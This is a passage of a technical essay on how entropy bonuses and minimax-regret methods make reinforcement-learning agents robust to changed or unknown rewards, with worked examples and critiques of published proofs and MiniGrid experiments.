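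If the limit applies separately in each state, as in the 2019 version, the set is the same for every policy and the worst-case return doesn't change. Changes that affect a whole state must then satisfy c(s) ≤ ε in every state, so the worst loss is ε wherever the agent goes. Policy entropy can protect against errors about which action is better within a state, but it gives the agent no reason to spread its visits over more states.

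Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on return under changed transition probabilities, and Ashlag and colleagues show that no entropy bonus exactly captures robustness to such changes.

### State entropy and its worst-case reward

For state entropy, Ashlag and colleagues prove an exact result about reward changes. Their limit on the cuts is

α ln[(1/S) Σ exp(c(s)/α)] ≤ ε

The left-hand side is a soft average of the reward cuts and lies between their mean and their maximum. It can measure the size of a reward change, since it is the smallest ε whose set contains that change.

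The proof uses convex duality, which in this case links the logarithm of a sum of exponentials to entropy. Let H(p) be the entropy of any distribution p over the states, and consider the quantity

Σ p(s)c(s) + αH(p)

At its maximum over p, the derivative c(s) − α ln p(s) − α must be the same in every state. So p(s) is proportional to exp(c(s)/α), and substituting this back gives a maximum of α ln Σ exp(c(s)/α). The policy's visit frequencies d form one such distribution and cannot exceed the maximum:

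Σ d(s)c(s) + αH(d) ≤ α ln Σ exp(c(s)/α) ≤ ε + α ln S

The second inequality is the limit on the cuts with α ln S added to both sides. Moving the entropy to the right bounds the lost return:

Σ d(s)c(s) ≤ ε + α(ln S − H(d))

Both inequalities become equalities when the adversary uses the full budget and picks cuts for which exp(c(s)/α) is proportional to d(s). The worst cut is therefore

c(s) = α ln(S·d(s)) + ε

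and the worst-case return is

Σ d(s)r(s) + αH(d) − α ln S − ε

The last two terms are the same for every policy, so an agent that maximises return plus α times state entropy also maximises its worst-case return, for any ε. If rewards depend only on the state, the uncertainty set is also the same for every policy, which makes this a genuine robust optimisation problem.

Ashlag and colleagues reach the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier equals 1 because the visit frequencies and the normalised exponentials both sum to 1. This step requires visit frequencies scaled by 1 − γ, but the paper's definition omits that factor.

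### The worst case for home

With α = 1 and ε = 0, the limit requires exp(c(s)) to average at most 1 over the four states. In the worst case for home, exp(c(s)) is four times the visit frequency of s.

| State | Home's d(s) | exp(c(s)) | Cut | Changed reward | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 1.03 | −0.03 | −0.721 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.22 | +0.045 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.36 | −1.02 | 1.02 | +0.092 |
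| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −3.22 | 3.22 | +0.032 |

Home's return falls by 0.55, from 0.70 to 0.15. The adversary adds 3.22 to the reward in state 4. This raises home's return by only 0.032, because home is rarely in that state, but it lowers the state's exponential from 1 to 0.04, which lets the adversary cut the reward in state 1 further. The worst case thus moves reward from common states to rare ones, whereas the worst change under a norm limit never raises any reward. In a state that the policy never enters, the best raise for the adversary is infinite, because it doesn't increase the policy's return.

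The theorem bounds return, not regret. Under home's worst-case reward, far earns 2.16, so home's regret is 2.01.

If the agent trains with the bonus at α = 1 and can mix home and far, it chooses far about 32% of the time. Its nominal return drops to 0.51, but its worst-case return is 0.35, compared with 0.15 for home alone. The worst reward for this mixture is about (0.29, 0.40, 0.69, 0.23), under which home and far both earn 0.35. The agent therefore has no regret under its own worst-case reward, as the minimax theorem implies, though it can still have regret under other rewards in the set.

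### The constant missing from the published table

Ashlag and colleagues compare three bonuses in a table of uncertainty sets, worst-case returns and worst-case rewards. In the state-entropy row, the average cut in a state works out to α ln d(s) + ε, which omits the α ln S term derived above. For home at α = 1 and ε = 0, the cuts would be −0.36, −1.61, −2.41 and −4.61. Because these cuts are negative, every reward would rise, and home would gain 0.83 in its supposed worst case. But the worst-case return in the same row is a loss of 0.55, which requires the α ln S term.

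The mistake affects the formula for the adversary's reward but not the theorem. The appendix first proves a version without α or S, then replaces ε with ε/α + ln S. Making the same substitution in the worst reward restores the missing term. The other two rows similarly omit α ln A and α ln(SA), and Brekelmans and colleagues' formula confirms the α ln A term when the reference policy is uniform. The same kind of constant caused the earlier confusion about policy entropy.

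With the constants restored, the comparison is as follows. The third bonus uses the joint visit frequency d(s, a) = d(s)π(s, a).

| Bonus | Limit on the cuts | Loss in the worst case | Worst cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Σ d(s) α ln[(1/A) Σₐ exp(c(s, a)/α)] ≤ ε | ε + α(ln A − average policy entropy) | α ln(A·π(s, a)) + ε |
| State entropy | α ln[(1/S) Σ exp(c(s)/α)] ≤ ε | ε + α(ln S − state entropy) | α ln(S·d(s)) + ε |
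| State–action entropy | α ln[(1/SA) Σ exp(c(s, a)/α)] ≤ ε | ε + α(ln SA − state–action entropy) | α ln(SA·d(s, a)) + ε |

Ashlag and colleagues describe the policy-entropy adversary as local, because its worst reward cut in a state depends only on the action probabilities there. The state-entropy adversary uses information about the agent's visits across the whole environment. State–action entropy is the sum of state entropy and average policy entropy, so its adversary uses both kinds of information.

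When rewards depend on actions, c(s) in the state-entropy row is the average cut over the actions that the policy takes in that state, so the set of allowed reward changes depends on the policy. If an agent never takes an action, its set allows any change to that action's reward, but an agent that relies on the action has no guarantee against such changes. The state–action limit is the same for every policy because it contains neither π nor d.

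The factors 1/S and 1/A weight all states or actions equally. Brekelmans and colleagues' version allows an unequal reference distribution over state-action pairs. If the reference distribution is applied to states alone, d₀(s) replaces 1/S and the worst cut becomes α ln(d(s)/d₀(s)) + ε. A smaller reference weight allows larger cuts in a state, which suits a designer who distrusts the reward there. With ε = 0, the adversary cuts the reward in home's state 4 if that state's reference weight is below 0.01, and raises it if the weight is above 0.01. The reference weights play the same role as the weights in the norm limits.

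### Small and large entropy weights

A second theorem by Ashlag and colleagues describes how the state-entropy set changes with α. By the duality above, the price of a reward change is

max over p of [Σ p(s)c(s) − α(ln S − H(p))]

Since ln S − H(p) is never negative, a larger α can only lower the quantity that ε bounds for each reward change. The set of changes that satisfy the same bound therefore grows.

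As α approaches zero, the measured size of a reward change approaches its largest cut to any state's reward. The set then contains every change that cuts no state's reward by more than ε, however much it raises other rewards. This is a one-sided ℓ∞ bound, which again gives the agent no reason to spread its visits across states.

As α grows without limit, the quantity bounded by ε approaches the average reward cut over the states, and the set contains every change whose average cut is at most ε. For large α, this quantity is roughly the average cut plus 1/(2α) times the variance of the cuts, so concentrating a change in a few states, with the same average cut, increases it only slightly.

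The large-α limit, which Ashlag and colleagues call ℓ1-like, resembles an ℓ1 limit only if the change raises no reward. The cuts then sum to at most Sε, which is an ℓ1 limit with S times the budget. If the change can also raise rewards, cuts and raises cancel in the average. For example, taking 100 from state 1 and adding 100 to state 4 gives an average cut of zero, so the limiting set contains this change even at ε = 0. Its ℓ1 size is 200, and it lowers home's reward by 69. Larger versions of this change also have an average cut of zero and can lower home's reward by any amount, so the limiting set gives no finite guarantee unless the agent visits every state equally often.

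At any finite α, the limit restricts the largest cut. With ε = 0, no state's reward can be cut by more than α ln S, even with unlimited raises elsewhere. At α = 1, this maximum is 1.39 for four states and 9.21 for 10,000, so the number of states has only a modest effect on it. There is no cap on how much a state's reward can be raised.

### The guarantee for a relocated goal

The table checks the guarantee for one reward change, moving the goal from state 1 to state 4, after training with three different entropy weights. The guarantee is the worst-case return when ε is the smallest value that allows this change.

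| Entropy weight α | Share of far | Price of the move | Guaranteed return | Actual return after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.86 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.02 | −0.53 | 0.34 |

The actual return rises with α, but the guarantee is highest for the middle weight. At α = 10, the guarantee also has to cover changes in the set that are much more harmful. Even the mixture with the highest state entropy, at about 58% far, is not perfectly uniform, so its guarantee falls without limit as α grows.

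The state-entropy set at α = 1 (middle row) gives a guarantee of 0.11. An ℓ1 set needs a budget of 2 to include the relocation, and the best possible guarantee at that budget is −0.35. The state-entropy set does better because it leaves out some changes that the ℓ1 set contains, such as lowering the reward in state 1 by 2 and changing nothing else. That change would need a budget of 0.95, well above the set's 0.24.

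A larger change can have a lower price. At α = 1, removing the goal's reward has a price of 0.36, but also placing a new reward in state 4 lowers the price to 0.24. The combined change has twice the ℓ1 size, but the raise offsets part of the cut. A change that only adds reward has a negative price. Adding 2 to state 4 has a price of −0.24, so home's guaranteed return goes up, although the change leaves home with a regret of 0.58. This measure of size would be of little help to a designer whose main worry is missing out on new rewards.

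The bonus also increases exposure to reward losses in rare states. The mixture trained at α = 1 visits state 4 with frequency 0.20, so a fall of 1 in the reward there lowers its expected reward by 0.20, compared with 0.01 for home. Whether protection against losing reward in common states justifies this extra exposure depends on which change is more likely, which the worst-case theorem does not address.

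### Bad runs under a known reward

All these guarantees concern average return, so individual runs can still go badly. Ashlag and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus can worsen the bad runs by any chosen amount, even when the reward never changes. They measure this with conditional value at risk, the average return over a fixed share of runs with the lowest returns, such as the worst tenth.

Their proof constructs a problem with two initial actions. The first always gives the same return. The second is a gamble between a terrible outcome and a very good one, with an average return just below that of the safe action. An agent without an entropy bonus always takes the safe action. An agent with the bonus loses almost no average return by randomizing between the two actions, so it gambles in about half of its runs.

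For example, suppose the safe return is 1 and the gamble returns −1,000 with probability 0.2 and just under 251.25 otherwise, so its average is just under 1. An agent that gambles half the time gets −1,000 in a tenth of its runs, so the average over its worst tenth is −1,000. An agent that always plays safe averages 1 over its worst tenth. Lowering the bad return and raising the good one enough to keep the gamble's average the same can make the gap between the two agents arbitrarily large.

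The construction works for any positive entropy weight, because the difference in average return between the two actions can be made small enough for the bonus to outweigh it. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on the variance of the return, so it encourages a dangerous gamble as much as a harmless alternative if both have the same average return and add the same entropy.

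## Regret bounds and preparation for an unknown reward

The guarantees so far are all lower bounds on a policy's return. Adding reward in a rarely visited state never lowers any policy's return, so it cannot affect these bounds. Suppose the designer thinks the reward is either the nominal (1, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 0, 2). Every policy gets its lowest return under the nominal reward, so the best worst-case policy is home, as if the other reward were impossible. Yet home has a regret of 0.58 under the second reward. An agent that minimises its largest regret instead chooses a mixture with 49% far, and falls at most 0.295 short of the best return under either reward.

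### Regret as a game

Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three stages. Let d be the visit frequencies of the agent's policy and g those of a rival policy.

regret under r = max over g of Σ [g(s) − d(s)] r(s)

largest regret = max over r in the uncertainty set of the regret under r

minimax regret = min over d of the largest regret

The problem is a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and an adversary then picks a reward from a set and a rival policy to maximize the rival's lead under that reward. If the agent can limit this lead to some bound, no policy beats its own by more than that bound under any reward in the set. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same criterion to the choice of training levels.

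Suppose the only two possible rewards are the nominal one and the relocated one, (0, 0, 0, 1). A mixture with share x of far has regret 0.60x under the nominal reward and 0.59(1 − x) under the relocated one. The worst-case regret is smallest where these two regrets are equal, at x = 0.59/1.19, or about 0.496.

| Policy | Nominal return | Return after relocation | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
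| Home | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Far | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 58.0% far (best lowest return) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 49.6% far (smallest largest regret) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both criteria lead to hedging here, because relocation removes reward from home as well as adding it elsewhere. Maximising the lowest return equalises the returns, at 0.35 in both cases. Minimising regret equalises the regrets instead, so the agent accepts a lower return after the relocation, when even the best policy earns only 0.60.

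The difference is larger when the set contains every change within an ℓ1 budget of ε. Applying Hölder's inequality to the rival's lead gives

largest regret = max over g of {Σ [g(s) − d(s)] r(s) + ε × largest |g(s) − d(s)|}

where r is the nominal reward. What matters is now the gap between the two policies' visit frequencies, and that gap can be large in a state the agent almost never enters. For home and far it is 0.60 in state 1 and 0.59 in state 4. With a budget of 2, cutting the reward in state 1 gives home a regret of 0.60, and raising the reward in state 4 gives it 0.58. Measured by lost return, the same two changes cost home 1.40 and −0.02.

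The mixture that minimizes the largest regret also shifts gradually as the budget grows. If home and far are the only options, its share of far is zero up to ε = 1 and (ε − 1)/(2ε) beyond that. At ε = 2, the share is 25% and the largest regret is 0.45. At the same budget, the mixture with the best worst-case return has 58% far and a largest regret of 1.04, compared with 0.60 for home alone. An agent that guards against low returns can therefore have more regret than one that ignores the uncertainty.

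Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, favour minimising regret because policies built for the worst-case return can perform poorly in most of the possible cases.

### Computing the best policy

For a fixed reward, finding the best rival is an ordinary planning problem. The trouble comes when the adversary can choose the reward too, because the rival's return multiplies two unknowns, its visit frequencies and the reward. Regan and Boutilier handle this by building up a list of threats:

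1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against the reward–rival pairs on the list. This is a linear program.
2. Search the whole uncertainty set for the pair that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no greater than the linear program's answer, stop. Otherwise add the pair to the list and repeat.

In the two-reward example, the list starts with one pair, the nominal reward with home as the rival. The linear program picks home, which has no regret on that pair. The search then finds a regret of 0.59 under the relocated reward, with far as the rival. After that pair is added to the list, the linear program picks the 49.6% mixture, and the next search finds no regret above 0.30.

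Regan and Boutilier found that the method needs few rounds, but that the search in the second step can be slow. They write this search as an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Letting those variables take fractional values speeds up the search, but it may then miss the worst pair, and the computed regret may be lower than the true regret.

Another approach considers only rival policies that are optimal for some reward in the set, since the adversary needs no others. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, divide the space of rewards into flat-sided regions, one for each such policy. Their algorithm starts in one region, finds its boundaries, and crosses each one to find the neighbouring policy. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of regions, which made it orders of magnitude faster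 than an earlier method. But the number of regions can be enormous. As Oh and Kim note, Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard in general.

The ℓ1 limit avoids this difficulty. Under a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner of the uncertainty set. An ℓ1 ball over S states has only 2S corners, each of which raises or lowers one state's reward by the full amount allowed. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can solve one planning problem per corner, then a single linear program for the policy. With separate limits for each state, the set is a box with 2^S corners. Ten states give 1,024 corners instead of 20, and 10,000 states give too many for any computer to list.

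Rigter and colleagues try to restore the Bellman recursion. They split regret into a sum of gaps, one per step, each measuring how much the chosen action falls short of the best one. An adversary then picks the worst model at every step. They claim that this gives the exact answer when the uncertainties are independent, but this fails for policies that randomise. In a single choice between two actions whose rewards can each be set independently to 0 or 1, tossing a coin has an expected regret of at most 0.5 whatever the rewards are. The recursion gives 1 as the smallest achievable regret, because its adversary sees the action before setting the rewards. For coupled uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues limit the adversary's extra power by making it keep the same model for several steps at a time.

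### Several policies instead of one

A designer can also reduce the uncertainty by asking a person about the reward. Regan and Boutilier use the minimax-regret solution to choose the questions, such as whether the reward in a given state is at least 0.5. In the two-reward example, asking this about state 4 shows which reward is correct. If the answer will arrive before the agent has to act, the agent can keep both home and far ready instead of compromising, then pick the right one with no regret.

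In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study how many policies are worth preparing. For example, a rescue team may only be able to train for a few plans, and will learn which roads are blocked shortly before it sets out. Given a finite list of possible environments, the task is to choose k policies that minimize the worst-case regret when the best of the k is used in each environment.

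This problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. The proof turns a Boolean formula into a set of environments, one for each clause. The agent's actions along a chain of states assign true or false to the formula's variables, and a policy has zero regret only if its assignment satisfies every clause. The proof requires deterministic policies and environments whose transitions differ. When only the reward is uncertain and there are finitely many possible rewards, choosing one randomised policy is a linear program that is easy to solve.

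The KAPS algorithm searches over ways to divide the environments into k groups and over deterministic policies for each group. It discards a branch once a lower bound shows that the branch cannot beat the best solution so far. With one policy and five minutes per problem, KAPS proved its answer optimal on nine of 13 test problems, while an existing integer-programming method did so on three.

The largest drop in regret always came from adding a second policy. In a small version of Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes, the best single policy had a regret of 1.00 across seven possible layouts, and two policies reduced it to zero. In a power-management problem with six possible environments, regret fell from 5.92 to zero. The benchmark closest to pure reward uncertainty is a machine-maintenance problem with unknown labour and material costs. KAPS found provably optimal pairs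 of policies for it within about 100 seconds, even with 100 possible cost combinations.

Part of the gain from a second policy may come from the ban on randomising. In the home–far example, the best single deterministic policy has a regret of 0.59, choosing by coin toss halves that, and adding a second policy reduces it to zero. Lutz and colleagues describe the restriction as mild because small sets of deterministic policies already reach very low regret on their benchmarks. That supports the restriction for two or more policies, but not for one. The approach also requires the agent to learn which environment it faces before it acts, so it does not cover an agent that has to discover a moved goal by experience.

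### Exploring before there is a reward

Preparing policies in advance requires a list of possible rewards. An agent without such a list can learn how the environment works, then plan once someone specifies the reward. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much experience this takes. Their agent first runs for episodes of H steps each without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, with values between 0 and 1 at each step, and must compute a good policy from the stored data alone.

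Their guarantee covers every later reward at once. With high probability, the same data let the agent find a policy within η of the best return, for any number of reward functions, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. Here return means the plain sum over the H steps. With S states and A actions, the number of episodes needed is at most of the order of

H⁵S²A/η²

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as η shrinks. Halving the permitted regret takes about four times as much data.

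The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and time step, invent a reward of 1 for being there at that time and 0 otherwise, and use a standard learning algorithm to find policies that reach it. On arrival, choose actions at random.
2. Collect data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and running it for an episode.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
4. When a reward arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

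Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. Some environments require at least on the order of H²S²A/η² episodes, whereas learning for a single known reward takes about H²SA/η². Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S, the number of states. Their proof uses a starting state whose actions lead to many end states with nearly equal probabilities. An agent that knows the reward can compare two actions by estimating only the average reward of each, but an agent preparing for any reward has to learn each action's whole distribution over end states.

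Later work reduced the dependence on H. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the invented rewards and directs exploration to where the agent is most uncertain about a policy's return, considering every policy and reward. The S² factor remains, as the lower bound requires. But *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a method for preparing for only N candidate rewards, which needs a number of samples that grows with S log N. If a designer can narrow the possibilities to 1,000 rewards, a factor of about 7 replaces a factor of S, apart from constants, which greatly reduces the number of samples needed in a large environment.

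These results cover relearning only when the agent is given the new reward function, in which case it needs no further experience. If nobody tells it that a goal has moved, it still has to find the new location by visiting it.

### Rarely visited and hard to reach

An agent cannot collect much data in states that are almost out of reach under every policy. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In their example, even the best action leads to one state with a probability of only one in a million, so that state is insignificant for δ = 10⁻⁵.

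Ignoring states that every policy rarely reaches is safe when rewards are bounded. Jin and colleagues set the threshold probability at δ = η/(2SH²). At most SH combinations of state and step can fall below it. Every policy reaches each of these with probability less than δ and can earn at most H in the rest of the episode, so together they contribute less than SH × δ × H = η/2 to any policy's return. With 100 states, ten steps and η = 0.1, the threshold is 0.000005, so the agent may ignore only states that every policy would reach less than once in 200,000 episodes.

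State 4 in the running example is a different case, because home rarely visits it but far spends 60% of its time there. Let the reach of a state be the highest visit frequency that any policy gives it. If the reward in state s rises by some amount, a policy's regret increases by at most

amount × [reach(s) − d(s)]

For home and state 4, the bracket is 0.59. For a state whose reach is one in a million, it is at most 0.000001, even if the agent never goes there. If the reward falls, regret increases by at most the size of the fall times d(s), and d(s) is small in both kinds of state. Regret can therefore increase most when the reward rises in a state that the agent could easily reach but rarely visits.

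The argument fails if rewards have no upper limit. A reward of one million in a state with a reach of one in a million is worth 1, which is what the original goal would be worth to an agent that never left it. All three norm limits rule this out, but Ashlag and colleagues' uncertainty set for state entropy does not.

### The case for starting from an even spread

Reward-free exploration prepares the agent's knowledge. Eysenbach and colleagues ask instead which policy it should start from, if it will adjust that policy once it knows the reward. The cost of adapting from visit frequencies d₀ is the score described earlier, the remaining regret plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

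cost = min over d of [regret of d under r + KL(d‖d₀)]

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that when the adversary may choose any reward, the best starting policy is the one with the smallest maximum KL divergence to any achievable policy.

The agent can always move all the way to the best policy g for the new reward, where its regret is zero and its divergence from d₀ is KL(g‖d₀). The sum of its regret and divergence therefore need never exceed the divergence of the farthest achievable policy from d₀.

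The adversary can force the agent to pay that much. It picks the farthest policy g and sets the reward to r(s) = ln(g(s)/d₀(s)), with a very large penalty in states that g never visits. If the agent adapts to d, the lead of g plus the KL penalty comes to

KL(g‖d₀) + KL(d‖g)

which is smallest when d = g, and then equals KL(g‖d₀). Changing the weight of the KL penalty does not change the best start, because the adversary can scale its reward to match.

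Eysenbach and colleagues show that this start is also the average of a set of "skills", policies trained to be as distinguishable as possible by the states they visit. All the skills are equally far from the average. Barring coincidences, there are at most S of them, while up to A^S deterministic policies can each be the best one for some reward. Using the best skill without further training will therefore often leave regret, so the skills are useful here for their average. Small policy sets did do well on Lutz and colleagues' short lists of environments.

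An appendix to *SEMDICE*, which presents a method for maximising state entropy, goes further and concludes that the best starting policy visits all states equally often. This is correct if the agent can go to any state and stay there. The policy farthest from the starting policy is then the one that stays in the state s that the starting policy visits least, at a divergence of ln(1/d₀(s)). This divergence is smallest, at ln S, when the starting policy visits each of the S states with frequency 1/S. But the appendix omits Eysenbach and colleagues' restriction to achievable policies.

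### When an even spread is the wrong start

In the home–far example, no mixture achieves an even spread. The closest mixture, which has the highest state entropy, is 58% far and has a worst adaptation cost of 0.47. The starting mixture that minimizes the worst adaptation cost is 46% far, with a worst cost of 0.33. The difference is modest, and it arises because maximizing state entropy and minimizing the worst adaptation cost are different objectives.

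Even when an agent can visit all states equally often, doing so may not be the best preparation for an unknown reward. Suppose an agent makes one choice at the start. Left takes it to state 1 for good, and right takes it to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. Choosing left a third of the time gives an even spread, with a worst cost of ln 3, or about 1.10. Choosing left half the time gives visit frequencies of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and lowers the worst cost to ln 2, or about 0.69. The agent cannot control whether it lands in state 2 or state 3, so it gains nothing by preparing for them separately.

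With more states, the error can become extreme. In one example, the first action leads to a waiting room half the time and otherwise to one of 1,000 rooms at random. The second action leads to the waiting room 90% of the time and to a special room 10% of the time. The agent stays wherever it lands, and the discount factor is close to 1. Maximising state entropy makes the agent choose the first action almost always, because that action spreads it over many rooms. The agent then visits the special room with a frequency of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, although it could be there 10% of the time. The starting policy that minimises the worst adaptation cost takes the second action in 58% of runs and visits the special room 5.8% of the time.

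Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, identify a related weakness of Shannon entropy, which can stay high even when an agent almost never tries some state–action pair. If an agent tries 99 of 100 pairs equally often and the last with frequency 0.0001, the entropy is 4.596, against a maximum of 4.605. But the agent needs about 10,000 samples on average to see every pair, compared with 519 if it tried them all equally often.

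Zhang and colleagues propose maximizing Rényi entropy, which for an order u between 0 and 1 equals ln(Σ dᵘ)/(1 − u). A low order puts more value on raising very small frequencies. In the example with the special room, order 0.5 raises the room's visit frequency to about 0.00002, or one run in 48,000. That is still low, but such a state can appear in a large dataset. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the data needed for reward-free planning. The bound matches Jin and colleagues' bound as the order approaches 0 and grows without limit as the order approaches 1, where Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. This does not prove that Shannon entropy always does badly, and it may do well in many environments.

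They also object to spreading visits over states alone. In a five-state chain, one action moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. The policy with the highest state entropy covers all the states but never tries some of the actions, so its data are useless if the reward is attached to one of those actions. A policy that maximises the order-0.5 entropy over state–action pairs covers every pair in 44 steps on average.

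The other assumption is the KL penalty, which grows only with the logarithm of rarity. If the new best policy stays in a single state, its divergence is 4.6 from a starting policy that visits the state 1% of the time and 9.2 from one that visits it 0.01% of the time. The penalty doubles, but the expected number of independent samples before the first visit rises from 100 to 10,000. In the special-room example, the entropy-maximising starting policy has a worst cost of only 3.8, although an agent following it would in practice never find the room. KL therefore greatly understates the difficulty of adapting when visits are rare and the agent must discover the reward by experience. It overstates the difficulty for an agent that already has an accurate model and the new reward function, since that agent can plan the new policy without further samples.

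The idealised adaptation step also searches directly over visit frequencies. A real algorithm changes a policy's parameters, and would have to explore to learn how those changes affect those frequencies.

Because the adversary can choose any reward, the nominal reward also has no effect on the choice of starting point. That suits an agent with no information about its future task, but not one that expects a limited change to a known reward. If home and far are the only options, home stays optimal under every ℓ1 change of size 1 or less, so an agent that starts from home never needs to adapt to one. An agent that starts from the 46% mixture incurs a total of about 0.20 in regret and adaptation even when the reward stays the same.

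## Experiments that change the reward without retraining

The proofs describe policies that are exactly optimal for their training objective. An agent that learns from samples only approximates such a policy, so researchers need experiments to find out whether an entropy bonus still helps. They usually train a policy on the nominal reward, freeze it and score it under a different reward.

### A moved goal in an empty grid

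Ashlag and colleagues tested goal relocation directly in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds where the agent can step forward, turn left or turn right. During training, the agent started in the top left corner of an empty 8-by-8 grid and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the bottom right corner. At test time, they moved the goal to a random square other than the start.

The experiment compared three training objectives: reward alone, reward with a policy-entropy bonus, and reward with a state-entropy bonus. All the agents learned with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of how good each state is. Ashlag and colleagues used 25 random seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes. For each bonus, they picked the largest weight that reduced nominal performance by less than 5%.

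Agents trained with the state-entropy bonus found the moved goal most often, followed by agents with the policy-entropy bonus and then agents trained on reward alone. Ashlag and colleagues plot the success rates as curves but do not list the values. They say state entropy helped most when the new goal was far from the old one, but they do not break down the results by distance.

The state-entropy agents also had a policy-entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it, so the comparison measures what state entropy adds to policy entropy, not its effect alone. Ashlag and colleagues also took a policy trained with both bonuses and continued training it for 2 million steps with state entropy only. Its policy entropy dropped significantly, but its return and state entropy did not, and the policy performed about as well under perturbations as before. This suggests that the extra robustness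 came mainly from state entropy.

### What the success rate measures

Ashlag and colleagues do not say whether the policy's input shows the goal. By default, MiniGrid shows the agent a 7 by 7 area of squares in front of it. An agent with that view might detect a nearby goal and turn towards it, although training with the goal always in one corner does little to teach this. An agent that cannot see the goal succeeds only if its route happens to cross the goal's square.

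For an agent that cannot see the goal, the average success rate has a simple form. On an open 8 by 8 grid the goal is equally likely to be on any of 63 squares, so

success rate = (expected number of different squares visited, not counting the start) / 63

A shortest route to the old corner crosses 14 squares after the start, for a success rate of 22%. If the outer ring of the grid is wall, as in MiniGrid's standard 8 by 8 map, the rate is 10 out of 35, or 29%. Choosing at random among the shortest routes doesn't change the rate, because they all cross the same number of squares. State entropy can raise such an agent's average only by making individual runs cross more squares, either through detours or through wandering after the agent finds the old corner empty. The 5% allowance may permit this. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving five steps late reduces the return by just under 5%,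 and detours would not lower a score that counted only arrivals.

Spreading runs over many routes does help with the hardest goal positions. An agent with one fixed shortest route never finds a goal on the 49 squares it misses, while an agent that spreads its runs as evenly as possible over the shortest routes visits every square in at least one-eighth of its runs. The state-entropy theorem concerns the worst reward in a set, but random relocation measures an average, so the success rate at the hardest position would test the theorem more directly. The experiment may already contain the data for this, since each objective had about 80 test episodes per position if the goal moved in every episode.

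Distance from the old goal is also a poor guide to how often the agent visits a square. The two squares next to the start are almost as far from the old goal as possible, but half of the evenly spread runs pass through each of them. The hardest squares, which include the other two corners, are seven moves from both the start and the old goal.

The scoring also differs from the theory, in which the agent collects reward for all the time it spends in a state. In MiniGrid, reaching the goal ends the episode, so only the first visit counts. Moving the goal therefore also changes the transitions, because runs end at the new square instead of the old corner. If the new goal gave a reward of 1 per step without ending the run, the scaled return averaged over all 63 positions would be (1 − d(start))/63. Any two policies that spend equal time at the start would then have the same average, and broad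 exploration would not improve it.

Return loss and regret are nearly equal in this test, because the agents almost always succeed before the goal moves and an agent trained for the new position would almost always succeed too. The gap between 100% and the agents' success rate after the move therefore measures both.

### Blocked paths and the number of runs

Ashlag and colleagues also froze their agents and changed the transitions. They placed a long wall across the grid at a random column, and in a simulated task called Pusher they put an obstacle between a puck and the place where a robot arm had to push it. State entropy clearly helped in both cases. When they scattered seven single-square obstacles over the grid, policy entropy alone did slightly better. These results support the idea that state entropy prepares an agent for one large local disruption, but they are only indirect evidence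 about rewards because the changes affected movement.

The Pusher experiments also revealed a practical problem. An agent cannot observe its own state entropy and has to estimate it from the states it visited in a batch of runs, or rollouts. The estimate uses nearest neighbours. Each visited state earns a bonus of

ln(1 + distance to its k-th nearest neighbour)

so the agent gains by visiting states far from the others in the batch. The definition of distance matters. In the grid, Ashlag and colleagues described each state by the agent's position and the direction it faced, with the direction coded as four zero-or-one entries. Unless they rescaled the coordinates, two directions on the same square are √2 apart, farther than two neighbouring squares. An agent could then earn some of the bonus by turning on the spot, which does not bring it any closer to a moved goal.

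Nearest-neighbour estimates of state entropy can need many runs, because with n runs and D-dimensional states their error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), compared with n^(−1/2) for estimates of return or policy entropy. Halving the error takes four times as many runs for return, 16 times as many for state entropy in four dimensions, and 1,024 times as many in ten. But in Pusher the estimate used only the puck's two coordinates, so the two rates are the same. Slow convergence is therefore a weak explanation for the result there, unless the constants differ greatly.

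Ashlag and colleagues' other explanation is that estimating entropy from too few runs encourages the wrong behaviour. They illustrate this with a 2×6 grid where the agent uses a single run. If the start and goal are in diagonally opposite corners, there are six shortest routes, each covering seven squares, while a zigzag detour covers 11.

| Behaviour | Entropy within one run | Entropy over many runs |
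|---|---|---|
| One fixed shortest route | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| A random choice among the six shortest routes | 1.95 | 2.36 |
| One fixed 11-square detour | 2.40 | 2.40 |

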